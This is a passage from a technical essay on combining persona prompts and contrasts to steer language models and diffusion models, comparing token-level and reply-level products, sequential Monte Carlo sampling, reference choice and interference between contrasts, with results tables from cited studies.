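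Traits that the finished text settles completely can still fail this test. Suppose that after *a*, a reply has the first trait exactly when it ends in *c* and the second exactly when it ends in *d*, and that the base writes each ending half the time. The traits are independent given the finished reply, because it settles both. Given only *a*, each trait has a probability of one half, but the probability of both is zero, whereas independence would give one quarter. Suppose also that after *b*, a reply has both traits if it ends in *c* and neither if it ends in *d*. Each trait again has a probability of one half, but the probability of both is now one half too. A program that uses only the separate probabilities treats *a* and *b* the same. It starts half of its replies with *a*, and none of those can have both traits.

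A similar problem arises with a single requirement if the program checks only whether the text has already broken it. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked for a continuation of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. A program that blocked only tokens that would immediately break the rule wrote "mortg" and "infl", and then couldn't finish the words. Conditioning on the whole text makes such beginnings less likely.

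### What FUDGE assumes

FUDGE avoids this problem for one trait because its predictors estimate whether the *finished* text will have that trait. If the predictor is accurate, multiplying its output by the model's next-token probabilities gives exactly the distribution conditioned on the trait. In one couplet, the tenth syllable of the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

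The classifier implied by a persona prompt also estimates, from a prefix, whether the finished text will have the persona's trait. So the terse persona already avoids openings that tend to lead to long replies. When traits are combined, neither method gives the probability that a single continuation will have all of them.

Yang and Klein are vague about the assumption they need. They list the ability to combine "multiple conditionally independent attributes" as an advantage of FUDGE, but don't say what the independence is conditional on. Since the predictors work on prefixes, the traits have to be independent given each prefix. For another task, writing about a topic, Yang and Klein concede that the assumption "may be imperfect".

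The topic task represents a subject, such as space, with a list of N words. For each word, a predictor estimates the probability that it will appear later in the text. Requiring every word would be too strict, so Yang and Klein require four chosen at random, which on average adds 4/N times the sum of the log-probabilities to the model's logits. The sum treats the words as independent, which is doubtful because a text that will mention a planet is more likely to mention an orbit too.

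FUDGE still worked well. Its texts contained an average of 0.59 different words from a separate list of related words, compared with 0.22 for unsteered GPT-2. Raters found 78% of its texts on topic, compared with 16% of GPT-2's. A simpler program that raised the logits of the listed words at every step, without looking ahead, averaged 0.14 and often repeated the list. Predicting whether each trait would appear later in the text clearly helped, but the test can't be used to measure how much the independence assumption hurt the results.

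### The physicist who is also an author

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared token-level and reply-level products. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find physicists who are also authors. They generated 200 completions with a beam search, which extended many partial texts in parallel and kept those with the highest token-level product. They then computed each completion's probability under both products, rescaling the reply-level probabilities to sum to 1 over the 200 completions.

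The token-level product gave "a great guy." too much probability relative to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely next token after either prompt, but it can lead to so many completions that each is improbable. As a benchmark, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions with the joint prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The reply-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the joint prompt's scores, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

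There are several reasons not to expect such a large gap for personas. The result comes from one pair of prompts on GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. The beam search also selected completions with high token-level scores, which narrows the range of those scores and tends to reduce their correlation with anything else.

The experiment multiplied the probabilities without dividing by a reference. A completion to which GPT-2 generally gives low probability will have low probability under all three prompts, which raises the correlation between the reply-level product and the joint prompt. The physicist prompt alone might also have correlated well with the joint prompt.

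The missing reference affects the token-level product too. In a plain product, the constant at each prefix is the sum of p₁(t|s) · p₂(t|s), which is small whenever the next token is uncertain, even if the prompts agree perfectly. If both prompts asked for a physicist, for example, the constant would still be small after "a" and much larger after "Carl". Some of the mismatch therefore comes from squaring a distribution, as in the example from *Sharpen Without Search*, rather than from combining two requests. Dividing by the base should reduce this effect for personas that change the base only a little.

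### Generalised means

Chan and colleagues treat the product as one member of a family of averages, the generalised means. With weights wₖ that sum to one, the combined distribution is

q(x) ∝ ( Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(x)^τ )^(1/τ)

The number τ determines how the average combines probabilities that differ between personas. As τ approaches 0, the average becomes the weighted geometric mean, which Chan and colleagues call the product. At τ = 1 it is the mixture. As τ becomes very negative, the average approaches the smallest of the probabilities, and as τ becomes very large, it approaches the largest. When τ is zero or less, a text gets zero probability if any persona gives it zero, but when τ is positive, this happens only if every persona does.

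Chan and colleagues prove that each of these averages, except the two extremes, minimises a weighted sum of divergences from the personas. The measure of divergence is different for each τ. This generalises the earlier theorem about KL divergence, whose two directions correspond to τ = 0 and τ = 1.

With equal weights, the family gives these results for the cautious and terse advisers in the mushroom example:

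| Average | τ | Long, no warning | Long, with warning | Short, no warning | Short, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mixture | 1 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 13% | 37% | 37% | 13% |
| Maximum | +∞ | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Lower values of τ give fewer replies with only one trait. But no value of τ favours the short reply with a warning over the long reply without one, because each persona gives each of them a probability of 0.16. The product of ratios favours the short reply with a warning because it also divides by the base. An average doesn't use the base, so seeking consensus between two personas differs from conditioning on both their traits.

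### Correcting the token-level product

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the reply-level product by writing many replies in parallel and keeping track of the constants that the token-level product discards. Each unfinished reply is called a particle and has a weight. For a product, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start M particles with no text and a weight of one.
2. Extend each unfinished particle by one token, drawn from the token-level product.
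3. Multiply the particle's weight by L(s), the constant that the program divided by when it drew the token.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw M new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and then give all of them the same weight. This copies promising replies and drops others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every reply has ended, then draw one reply in proportion to the final weights.

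The test in step 4 uses the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals M when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90% of M.

In the two-token example, 100 particles would split into about 50 that start with a and 50 that start with b. After the second token, each particle starting with a has weight 0.36 and each starting with b has weight 1, so the replies starting with a have 18 of the total weight of 68, or 26%, as in the reply-level product. With one particle, the weight has no effect, and the algorithm reduces to ordinary token-level steering. As the number of particles grows, the result approaches the reply-level product.

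Lew and colleagues had already used the method to combine prompts in 2023. They describe the weights as a form of "hindsight" that penalises a text according to how hard it was to continue. They found that drawing tokens from the product of both prompts worked better than drawing from one prompt and using the other only for the weights.

Loula and colleagues later applied the method to code and other structured text, where a grammar determines which tokens are allowed. Adding the weights to token-level decoding raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7%, but barely changed it on a planning task (8.6% and 8.3%). They call such gains modest, and suggest that token-level decoding may do less harm in code than in ordinary prose.

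### Results and cost

Chan and colleagues tested combinations of two prompts on five tasks: sorting words, writing SQL database queries, writing structured data in JSON, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). Each test used 100 questions and ten particles. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, in that order. "Product" here means the geometric mean, which is equivalent to two contrasts at half strength.

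| Task | Better single prompt | Minimum | Product | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 / 13.6 / 26.2 | 43.2 / 16.0 / 29.0 | 41.2 / 15.8 / 28.5 | 37.5 / 9.6 / 27.3 |
| SQL | 36.9 / 54.5 / 36.4 | 42.4 / 56.4 / 35.8 | 41.9 / 56.2 / 35.7 | 39.3 / 52.4 / 33.6 |
| JSON | 86.1 / 95.9 / 87.8 | 89.7 / 95.6 / 88.3 | 88.9 / 95.5 / 87.1 | 86.9 / 95.5 / 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.6 / 84.8 / 15.4 | 76.5 / 79.1 / 28.4 | 78.1 / 77.2 / 33.1 | 73.4 / 75.0 / 3.9 |
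| MMLU | 58.3 / 73.3 / 77.2 | 57.2 / 72.8 / 75.2 | 54.5 / 72.8 / 75.3 | 49.7 / 71.9 / 74.2 |

The product beat the better prompt in 8 of the 15 cases, and the minimum did so in 9. Outside MMLU, the product still fell short in 4 of 12 cases, so the paper's description of the improvements as consistent everywhere except MMLU is too strong. Most of those losses were small, but on GSM8K Qwen scored more than seven points lower with the product than with the better prompt. Combining prompts helped most on questions that both prompts got right some of the time, and did little when one prompt already succeeded or both failed.

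Both averages beat the mixture in nearly every case. An exact mixture can't beat the better prompt, because its accuracy is the average of the two prompts' accuracies. Comparing the mixture's score with that average also checks the sampler. For Phi on GSM8K, the two prompts average about 10%, but the mixture scored 3.9%. For Llama on SQL, they average about 37%, and the mixture scored 39.3%. With ten particles, the sampler's accuracy can therefore differ from an exact mixture's by several points.

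Isolating the effect of working at the level of replies requires comparing each average with its token-level version, not with single prompts. On word sorting with Phi, sequential Monte Carlo raised the product's accuracy from 26.2% to 28.5% and the minimum's from 26.6% to 29.0%, but both pairs of 95% confidence intervals overlap. For the minimum and the product, accuracy generally rose over the first few particles and levelled off at around ten. Runs that came closer to the reply-level distribution also tended to be more accurate for these two averages, though not for the mixture or the maximum.

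Adjusting the resampling threshold, or never resampling, changed accuracy by less than a point. Most of the benefit at ten particles therefore comes from the weights, and a developer could get much of it by generating ten replies with ordinary steering and drawing one in proportion to its accumulated L(s). Chan and colleagues also tried the minimum with more than two prompts, which helped Llama and Phi but lowered Qwen's accuracy on word sorting and SQL.

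The method is slow. For the JSON task, average times per question were as follows.

| Model | One prompt | Token-level combination | 10 particles | 75 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.33 s | 1.93 s | 4.62 s | 19.54 s |
| Qwen | 0.27 s | 2.19 s | 4.86 s | 26.24 s |

Running two prompts should take roughly twice as long as running one, so the six- to eightfold slowdown of the token-level combination probably comes mostly from the implementation. Combining different models took 76 to 155 seconds with ten particles, because models that divide text into different tokens have to be combined byte by byte. Personas prompted from the same model use the same tokens, so they don't need to be combined this way.

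The prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words or with different examples, so they had the same correct answer. The experiments therefore show that agreement between prompts can help a model find a right answer. Chan and colleagues did not test whether a reply can combine two different manners, or evaluate open-ended writing or dialogue.

Longer replies are also harder to sample. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) tested sequential Monte Carlo as a way to sample from a single model's reply distribution raised to the fourth power. Each token adds a term to the log of a particle's weight, so the weights differ more as the text gets longer. With 64 particles, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end all the particles descended from only six beginnings. A simpler method that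 periodically kept the most likely partial replies achieved most of the gains in accuracy. Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the reply-level distribution more closely, but the improvements were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks.

Weights should vary less for mild persona contrasts, where L(s) stays close to 1, than for a fourth power. Strong or conflicting contrasts would make the weights vary widely again, and a chatbot's reply can easily run to several hundred tokens. One possible remedy is to estimate how promising a partial reply is before finishing it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* trains a function to do this, so that the program can concentrate on promising particles early. Loula and colleagues object that such training takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each problem, which here could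 mean each new combination of personas.

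## The choice of reference, and traits that never occurred together

In the examples so far, the base model sometimes writes replies with all the wanted traits. But a developer may want a combination that nobody has written, such as a pirate who explains tax law with a solicitor's caution. Conditioning on both traits can't produce such replies, because the conditional distribution is undefined if no base text has both.

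### Why conditioning cannot leave the training data

Suppose the base model never produces a short reply that includes a warning. A cautious persona made by filtering the base model for warnings then produces only long replies, and a terse persona made by filtering for short replies produces only replies without warnings. Each persona gives zero probability to every reply the other can produce, so their product is zero for every reply and can't be rescaled into a probability distribution.

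Softmax never gives exact zeros, but a weaker form of the limit remains. Since the ratio of persona a's distribution to the base cannot exceed 1/P(a),

p₁(x) · p₂(x) / p₀(x) ≤ p₂(x) / P(a)

A reply that the second persona almost never writes gets a very low score before rescaling, unless the first persona is very rare.

This bound holds only if the reference includes the persona. Suppose instead that the reference is a neutral adviser who gives a warning in one reply in a thousand and, independently, is brief in one in a thousand. A brief reply with a warning then has a probability of one in a million under the reference. If each persona shows the other's trait once in a thousand replies, the reply has a probability of about one in a thousand under each persona, and its score is 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.000001 = 1. The formula can therefore give a high score to a combination that both personas almost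 never produce. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this score, because the formula is no longer conditioning on anything the base writes.

### Nine objects in one picture

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) gives a different justification. At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the gradient of the log-probability, called the score. A program can add contrasts between scores in the same way it adds contrasts between logits.

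The test case is CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple solid objects. Each distribution pᵢ consists of pictures with a single object at place i, and the goal is a picture with objects at several places at once. Pictures with more than one object have zero probability under every pᵢ, so neither the plain product nor conditioning can describe the goal.

Their standard of success is projective composition, which Kumar and colleagues later adopted for text. For each distribution pᵢ, a function fᵢ extracts the features that pᵢ should control, such as the pixels around place i. A distribution q is a projective composition if, for every i, fᵢ(x) has the same distribution under q as under pᵢ. There may be many such distributions or none. For example, none exists if two personas are both supposed to control length, but one is brief in 80% of replies and the other in 20%.

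The product formula gives a projective composition if the distributions are *factorised conditionals*. This means that the coordinates of x divide into separate groups, one group Mᵢ for each pᵢ and one for the background, such that

- the groups are independent of one another under the reference r;
- each pᵢ has the same distribution as r outside its own group Mᵢ;
- under each pᵢ, the group Mᵢ is independent of everything else.

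Everything outside Mᵢ then cancels in the ratio:

pᵢ(x) / r(x) = pᵢ(x on Mᵢ) / r(x on Mᵢ)

Multiplying r by all these ratios replaces the reference's distribution on each group with the one from the matching pᵢ. In the CLEVR case, each contrast adds one object to an empty scene and leaves the other pixels unchanged. Bradley and colleagues also prove that an ordinary diffusion sampler produces this combined distribution, because adding noise to each pixel separately keeps the groups independent.

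They tried to combine up to nine places in three ways, using the reference as the distribution to steer.

| Reference | Pictures for each place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | One object there | Several objects combine, but quality falls as their number grows |
| One object at a random place | One object there | Fails, often with no objects at all |
| One to five objects at random places | One object there and up to four elsewhere | More than five objects can appear, with artefacts at high numbers |

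The first two experiments differ only in the reference. The second uses the average over all the places, as the derivation for Composable Diffusion requires. In the first, the factorised structure holds only approximately because objects cast shadows and can hide one another, and these effects matter more as the scene gets more crowded.

### Why the average is a poor reference

The mushroom example shows how a sum of contrasts can remove the traits it should add. We can treat the original base as a neutral adviser and add a friendly persona that raises friendly replies from 20% to 80% without changing warnings or length. Alternatively, we can use the average of the personas as both the reference and the distribution to steer.

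| Personas | Reference | Replies with every trait | Replies with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, terse | Neutral adviser | 64% | 4% |
| Cautious, terse | Average of the two | 34% | 34% |
| Cautious, terse, friendly | Neutral adviser | 51% | 1% |
| Cautious, terse, friendly | Average of the three | 13% | 51% |

A reply with none of the traits is unlikely under every persona, so it is unlikely under their average. The formula for three personas divides by that average twice, which makes such replies common again. With two personas, the result is the harmonic mean of their distributions.

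Bradley and colleagues work out a similar case exactly. A picture consists of n numbers, and condition i sets the i-th number to 1 and the rest to 0, with some noise. They look for the most probable picture in which all n numbers are equal. With the all-zero picture as reference, every number is 1, as intended. With the average as reference, every number is 1/n. Such a picture has the same probability under each condition as under the average, so all the ratios are 1 and the contrasts have no effect.

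The third CLEVR experiment also used an average as its reference, but each picture contained other objects at random places. Guaranteeing one object in a cluttered scene barely changes the scene as a whole, so the average of the distributions with one guaranteed object is close to the distribution with none guaranteed. In a simplified version with n places, each occupied with probability q, the mean squared relative difference between the average and the distribution without a guarantee is (1 − q)/(nq). With q = 0.3, this is 0.26 for nine places and 0.023 for a hundred. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why the average works fairly well in text-to-image models, whose training pictures usually contain many things.

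### Changes to separate parts

The groups can be colour channels as well as regions of a picture. On CLEVR's grey background, a yellow object differs from its surroundings mainly in the blue channel. Yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, which have about as much blue as the background, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones.

The groups can also be abstract features, such as style and content. If some reversible transformation of the pictures separates the features, the product combines them correctly, even if that transformation is unknown. This second theorem covers only the final distribution. An ordinary diffusion sampler is guaranteed to reach that distribution when the transformation is a rotation of the coordinates, but not in general. According to the theorem, yellow and red should combine, but both the ordinary sampler and more elaborate ones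 failed to combine them.

With SDXL, a large text-to-image model, adding "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" produced an image of a dog in a red hat. Adding "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" produced a strange image, because both prompts specify the subject.

When the parts are separate, a sum of contrasts can do better than a joint condition. *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to draw two handwritten digits side by side, but withheld many pairs. On eight unseen pairs, the diffusion model made 323 errors when it received both digits as one condition and 171 when separate contrasts for the two digits were added. For a second kind of model, the numbers were 158 and 99. Using the sum for only the first 15% of the denoising steps, and the joint condition for the rest, was enough to raise the diffusion model's accuracy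 from 87.2% to 92.5%.

A joint condition can also generalise if the model has learned to keep the parts separate. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained three models on the same CLEVR scenes of one to three objects, then tested whether they could generate scenes with more. The first model's condition marked every object on a grid, and it could generate up to seven objects. The second model's grid marked only one object, and it could generate up to two. The third received a list of coordinates and could generate up to three. Bradley then rebuilt the second model so that the score at each pixel could depend only on nearby pixels and nearby conditions, and it could generate up to nine. Since the training data and conditions were unchanged, this is good evidence that locality caused the improvement.

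Bradley also proves that a conditional distribution divides into separately controlled parts exactly when its score has this kind of local dependence. SDXL mostly lacks it at the pixel level, where each word in a prompt affected different regions of the picture about equally. Concepts were partly separated inside the network. The average cosine similarity between the effects of two concepts was 0.27 to 0.33 if they came from different categories, such as an animal and an art style, and 0.41 to 0.47 if they came from the same one. Complete separation would require a similarity of zero, so style and subject still overlap a good deal.

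### When training data lack a combination

In the invitation example, dividing by the base corrected for most formal replies being cold. This works only if some formal texts are warm, because otherwise the data don't show what formality looks like without coldness.

Gaudi and colleagues, whose CoInD study measured how far image models depart from conditional independence, analyse a small case of this. Two attributes each take the value −1 or +1, and the data for each combination form a round cluster centred on those coordinates. The training data lack the combination (+1, +1). Every training point whose first attribute is +1 therefore comes from the cluster at (+1, −1), and every point whose second attribute is +1 comes from (−1, +1). With the average of the training data as reference, the sum of the two contrasts generates a blob between these two clusters. With the cluster at (−1, −1) as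 reference, the centres add up correctly:

(+1, −1) + (−1, +1) − (−1, −1) = (+1, +1)

As with the empty scene, the reference that works is the one that has neither attribute.

CoInD changes the training instead of the reference. For a random pair of attributes a and b, it adds the penalty

‖ s(a,b) − s(a) − s(b) + s(∅) ‖²

where s(a) is the model's score when it receives only attribute a, and s(∅) is its score with no attributes. The expression inside the bars is the gradient of log R, the term that a sum of contrasts leaves out, so a penalty of zero means that the sum equals the joint condition. Training on the combinations that do occur then also determines what the sum gives for the missing ones. Too large a penalty backfires, because the model can satisfy it by ignoring the attributes altogether.

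The table gives the percentage of generated images in which classifiers found the requested attributes. When some combinations were missing from the training data, the test used only those combinations.

| Training data | Sum, ordinary training | Sum, with penalty | Both labels at once, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, all combinations equally common | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Coloured digits, some combinations rarer | 86.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
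| Coloured digits, some missing | 7.4 | 52.4 | 68.8 |
| Three-dimensional shapes, some missing | 51.6 | 91.1 | 99.6 |
| Faces without smiling men, new model | 10.6 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Faces without smiling men, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 14.2 | 49.2 | 58.6 |

The gains are large on digits and shapes. The average for missing digit-colour combinations is 52.4%, but individual combinations range from almost zero to over 90%. For faces, the penalty made the new model's images more realistic but slightly less likely to show the requested attributes. The paper nevertheless describes its method as better on both measures. Stable Diffusion had presumably seen smiling men before the fine-tuning, so its result is not a clean test of an unseen combination.

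Supplying both labels at once did at least as well as the sum in nearly every row, so the penalty isn't a reason for developers to prefer sums. The penalty also requires labelled attributes and retraining whenever the set of attributes changes.

Other work suggests that ordinary training won't solve the problem. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026), a study of robot control, measured an average departure from independence of 0.45 on training tasks and 1.08 on unseen ones. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off as training continued, and encoding the conditions separately helped only a little.

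### Errors where the data are thin

A combination can also be possible but extremely rare. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* that the main problem in such cases is the model's own errors. A model learns its scores from typical examples of each condition, but the sum uses those scores on examples that are atypical of every condition.

Two of their experiments use points in a plane. In the first, the base is a round cloud, and each of two conditions stretches it along its own axis. The correct combination is wide in both directions, so many of its points lie in corners where training data is scarce. In the second, each condition selects four of six clusters, and the combination consists of the two clusters that both conditions select, which are common in training. The samplers used weighted particles, similar to the sequential Monte Carlo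 method for text. The table gives the distance from the correct distribution.

| Experiment | Scores | 1 particle | 16 particles | 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched clouds, rare in training | Learned | 0.39 | 1.97 | 2.82 |
| Stretched clouds, rare in training | Exact | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Shared clusters, common in training | Learned | 1.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Shared clusters, common in training | Exact | 1.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

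Extra particles corrected the sampler when the combination was common, but made it much worse when the combination was rare. The stretched clouds are factorised conditionals, so with exact scores all particles have equal weights and there is nothing to correct. With learned scores, the weights differ only because of the model's errors, and resampling favours particles whose weights those errors raise. Similarly, a program that corrects a token-level product by weighting whole replies may amplify errors if the combination of personas is very unusual.

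A third experiment, with pictures of rooms, is less convincing. When all combinations were common in training, a couch and a painting usually appeared together, but a couch and a coffee table, which compete for floor space, often didn't until the sampler used more particles. In the version with rare combinations, couches and paintings often appeared alone. This is correct for the stated target, although Soiffer and colleagues count it as a failure. The base and both conditions each contained both objects in only 1.7% of pictures, and each condition showed its own object alone in 95%. With these figures, the product formula gives each object alone about half the time and both together in under 1% of pictures. The warped shapes in many pictures do, however, point to errors in the learned scores.

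It is also unclear whether one shared model or several separate ones handle unseen combinations better. Soiffer and colleagues found larger errors with a separate model for each condition. But Gaudi and colleagues found that separate models did better when combinations were missing, succeeding on 62% of unseen shape combinations, compared with 52% for a single model without the penalty. These results don't settle whether to combine personas from prompts or from separately fine-tuned models.

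### References for personas

The closest test with text is small. Kumar and colleagues trained tiny GPT-2-style models on a version of their letter-replacement example. One model changed every A to K, and another changed every M to B. When the reference was a model that copies the string unchanged, the sum made both replacements.

The reference here is the copying model, which corresponds to the empty scene. If the reference were instead the average of the two replacing models, it would give K a probability of about one half at an A. The model that only changes M gives K almost no probability there, so its ratio for K would be almost zero. The other model's ratio for A would also be almost zero, because that model replaces A and so gives it almost no probability.

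The following claims about personas are inferred from images and toy examples. A neutral persona is probably a better reference than the average of a handful of strong personas, for the reason the mushroom example shows. It is less clear whether the unprompted model is a good reference. Its training text mixes traits in many combinations, so it is more like a cluttered scene than a picture of one object. It may therefore work well for common, loosely related traits, and less well for traits that rarely appear together.

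A persona that looks neutral may not be. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested how well language models simulate users with particular preferences. Its baseline persona already preferred "low-risk, safe options" and was "security-conscious", so the study included a control without those two clauses. Suppose a developer steers the original mushroom base, which warns in 20% of replies, but uses a reference that warns in 50%. The cautious contrast then raises warnings only to 50%, not 80%. Adding the terse contrast brings them back to 20%, because the terse persona warns less often than the reference. Before combining contrasts, a developer can compare how often the terse persona and the reference give warnings. If the rates differ, the terse contrast also affects caution.

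Factorised conditionals are harder to find in text than in pictures, because tone and subject matter rarely occupy separate tokens. In "the patient expired", the word "expired" conveys both the death and the formal tone. *Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration* (2026) makes a related point about models that fill in sequences. Combining them position by position is well defined only if each model treats the positions independently. Models that use context don't, so the paper defines the combination over whole sequences.

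Tone and content might still be separate as features if a writer first decides what to report and then how to word it. The feature theorem would then support the reply-level product, but not the token-level one.

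## When one persona contrast weakens or cancels another

Most pairs of personas affect some of the same features of a text. A formal persona and a warm one both influence the greeting, the verbs and the sign-off, so adding the contrast for one usually changes how strongly the text shows the other. Any such change is called interference, whether it helps or harms. A short formula gives its direction and initial size.

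### The covariance rule

Write cᵢ(x) for persona i's contrast, log pᵢ(x) − log rᵢ(x). The steered distribution is then

q(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(x) )

Suppose a developer raises the strength wᵢ by a tiny amount ε. Texts whose cᵢ is above the current average gain probability, and texts below it lose some. After rescaling, q(x) changes by about ε · q(x) · ( cᵢ(x) − E[cᵢ] ), where E is the average over texts drawn from q. Multiplying this change by another persona's contrast cⱼ(x) and adding up over all texts gives the effect on that contrast's average:

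dE[cⱼ] / dwᵢ = E[cᵢ·cⱼ] − E[cᵢ]·E[cⱼ] = Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The covariance is positive if texts that score above average on one contrast tend to score above average on the other, and negative if they tend to score below average. The rule is symmetric, so if more formality lowers the warm contrast at some rate, more warmth lowers the formal contrast at the same rate. When i and j are the same persona, the covariance is a variance, so raising a contrast's strength never lowers its own average. Any other score can replace cⱼ, such as the share of warm replies. The rule holds for a single next token and for a reply-level product, but not for whole replies from a token-level product, because that product has a different normalizing constant at each prefix.

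In the invitation example, a quarter of the base's formal replies are warm, compared with a third of its casual ones. Adding only a formal-minus-informal contrast at strength one multiplies the weight of formal replies by 9 and divides that of casual ones by 9, so the share of warm replies falls from 30% to 25%. Under the base, the covariance between this contrast and warmth is −0.088. If the covariance stayed constant, the share would fall by almost nine points, but it shrinks to −0.007 at strength one because 98% of replies are then formal and few casual ones remain.

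The independence assumption holds in this example, so with the base as reference, the sum of the formal and warm contrasts is still exactly the conjunction. The contrasts interfere because formal replies are colder in this base, and a method that removed the interference would no longer condition on the two traits.

Independence can also fail without interference. Length and warnings are unrelated in the mushroom example, so the terse contrast has no effect on warnings. But if the same careless readers judged both traits, the labels would be dependent given the reply, and the sum of the contrasts would not match the conjunction. A test for interference therefore can't rule out failed independence, or the reverse.

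### A three-token example

The covariance also has to come from the right distribution. Suppose the base gives three tokens equal probability, and two personas have these contrasts:

| Token | First contrast | Second contrast | Sum | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 87% | 5% | 27% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12% | 91% | 73% |
| C | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2% | 5% | 0.5% |

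Adding the second contrast cuts the probability of A, the first persona's favoured token, from 87% to 27%. The two contrasts have equal peaks, but the second lowers A, while the first has no effect on B, the second persona's favoured token.

Under the uniform base, the covariance of the two contrasts is zero, so checking only there would miss the interference. With the first contrast at full strength, most of the probability is on A. The second contrast lowers A, and the covariance is −0.60. Raising the second contrast to full strength then reduces the first contrast's average from 1.70 to 0.53.

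### Kinds of cancellation

A persona can lose its effect in several ways that look alike in the finished text but need different fixes. The table shows four of them, again with a uniform base. Each cell lists the numbers for tokens A, B and C.

| Kind | First contrast | Second contrast | Sum | First alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cancellation | 2, 0, −2 | −2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
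| Partial cancellation | 2, 0, −2 | −1, 2, −1 | 1, 2, −3 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 27%, 73%, 0.5% |
| Shared component counted twice | 2, −1, 1 | −1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 71%, 4%, 26% | 21%, 21%, 58% |
| Bland token | 2, −4, 0 | −4, 2, 0 | −2, −2, 0 | 88%, 0.2%, 12% | 11%, 11%, 79% |

Two persona contrasts cancel completely only if they are exact opposites, such as a terse persona and an equally talkative one. Adding them gives back the base model, even if both strengths are doubled.

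Partial cancellation is more common, because most personas include traits that aren't in their names. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of combining a "formal response" with a "child's tone". Children write informally, so the child's tone makes the response less formal, although nobody asked for informality.

The two science readers are a case of a shared component, the topic of science.

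A default-assistant reference causes a similar problem when the personas all differ from it in the same way. Suppose the default assistant is accurate in 90% of its replies and each of three personas in 80%. Each persona lowers the odds of an accurate reply from 9 to 4. If the assistant is both the base and the reference, three contrasts at strength one subtract the assistant's log-probabilities three times and multiply the odds by (4/9)³. Accuracy then falls to 44%, although each persona alone lowers it by only ten percentage points.

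A bland token wins because neither persona disfavours it. A pirate favours "arr" and avoids "pursuant", a solicitor does the reverse, and both find "the" acceptable. If each persona's dislike of the other's vocabulary outweighs its liking for its own, the sum suppresses both vocabularies. This is partly why the token-level product favours openings such as "a great guy". A developer can check the separate contrasts for the winning token, which are near zero if the token is bland and positive if it reflects a shared component.

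### Measuring an interaction

A four-prompt design separates the effects that each persona has alone from any effect that appears only when they are combined. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) ran a model with a persona, with a task, with both and with neither, then subtracted the two single effects on its internal activations from the joint effect to get the interaction. The same subtraction on the log-probabilities of a text, with a second persona in place of the task, gives log R up to a constant when the joint prompt stands in for the conjunction.

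Large interference can occur without any interaction, as an experiment on warmth and sycophancy shows. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that is kind to its users without flattering them. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat by adding vectors to its activations. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for answers with and without a trait. The scores below are the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the answer showing the trait.

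| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after orthogonalising the vectors | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Reducing sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points, and adding the warmth vector recovered only 3.5 of them. Xu's subtraction takes the joint effect on warmth (−31.5) and subtracts the two single effects (−35.0 and +4.5), which leaves an interaction of only −1.0. Almost all of the loss was therefore visible before anyone combined the vectors. Scoring each persona alone on every wanted trait takes little work and would catch this kind of interference, but it would miss the three-token kind, in which the effect of the second contrast depends on the first.

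### How much each attribute loses

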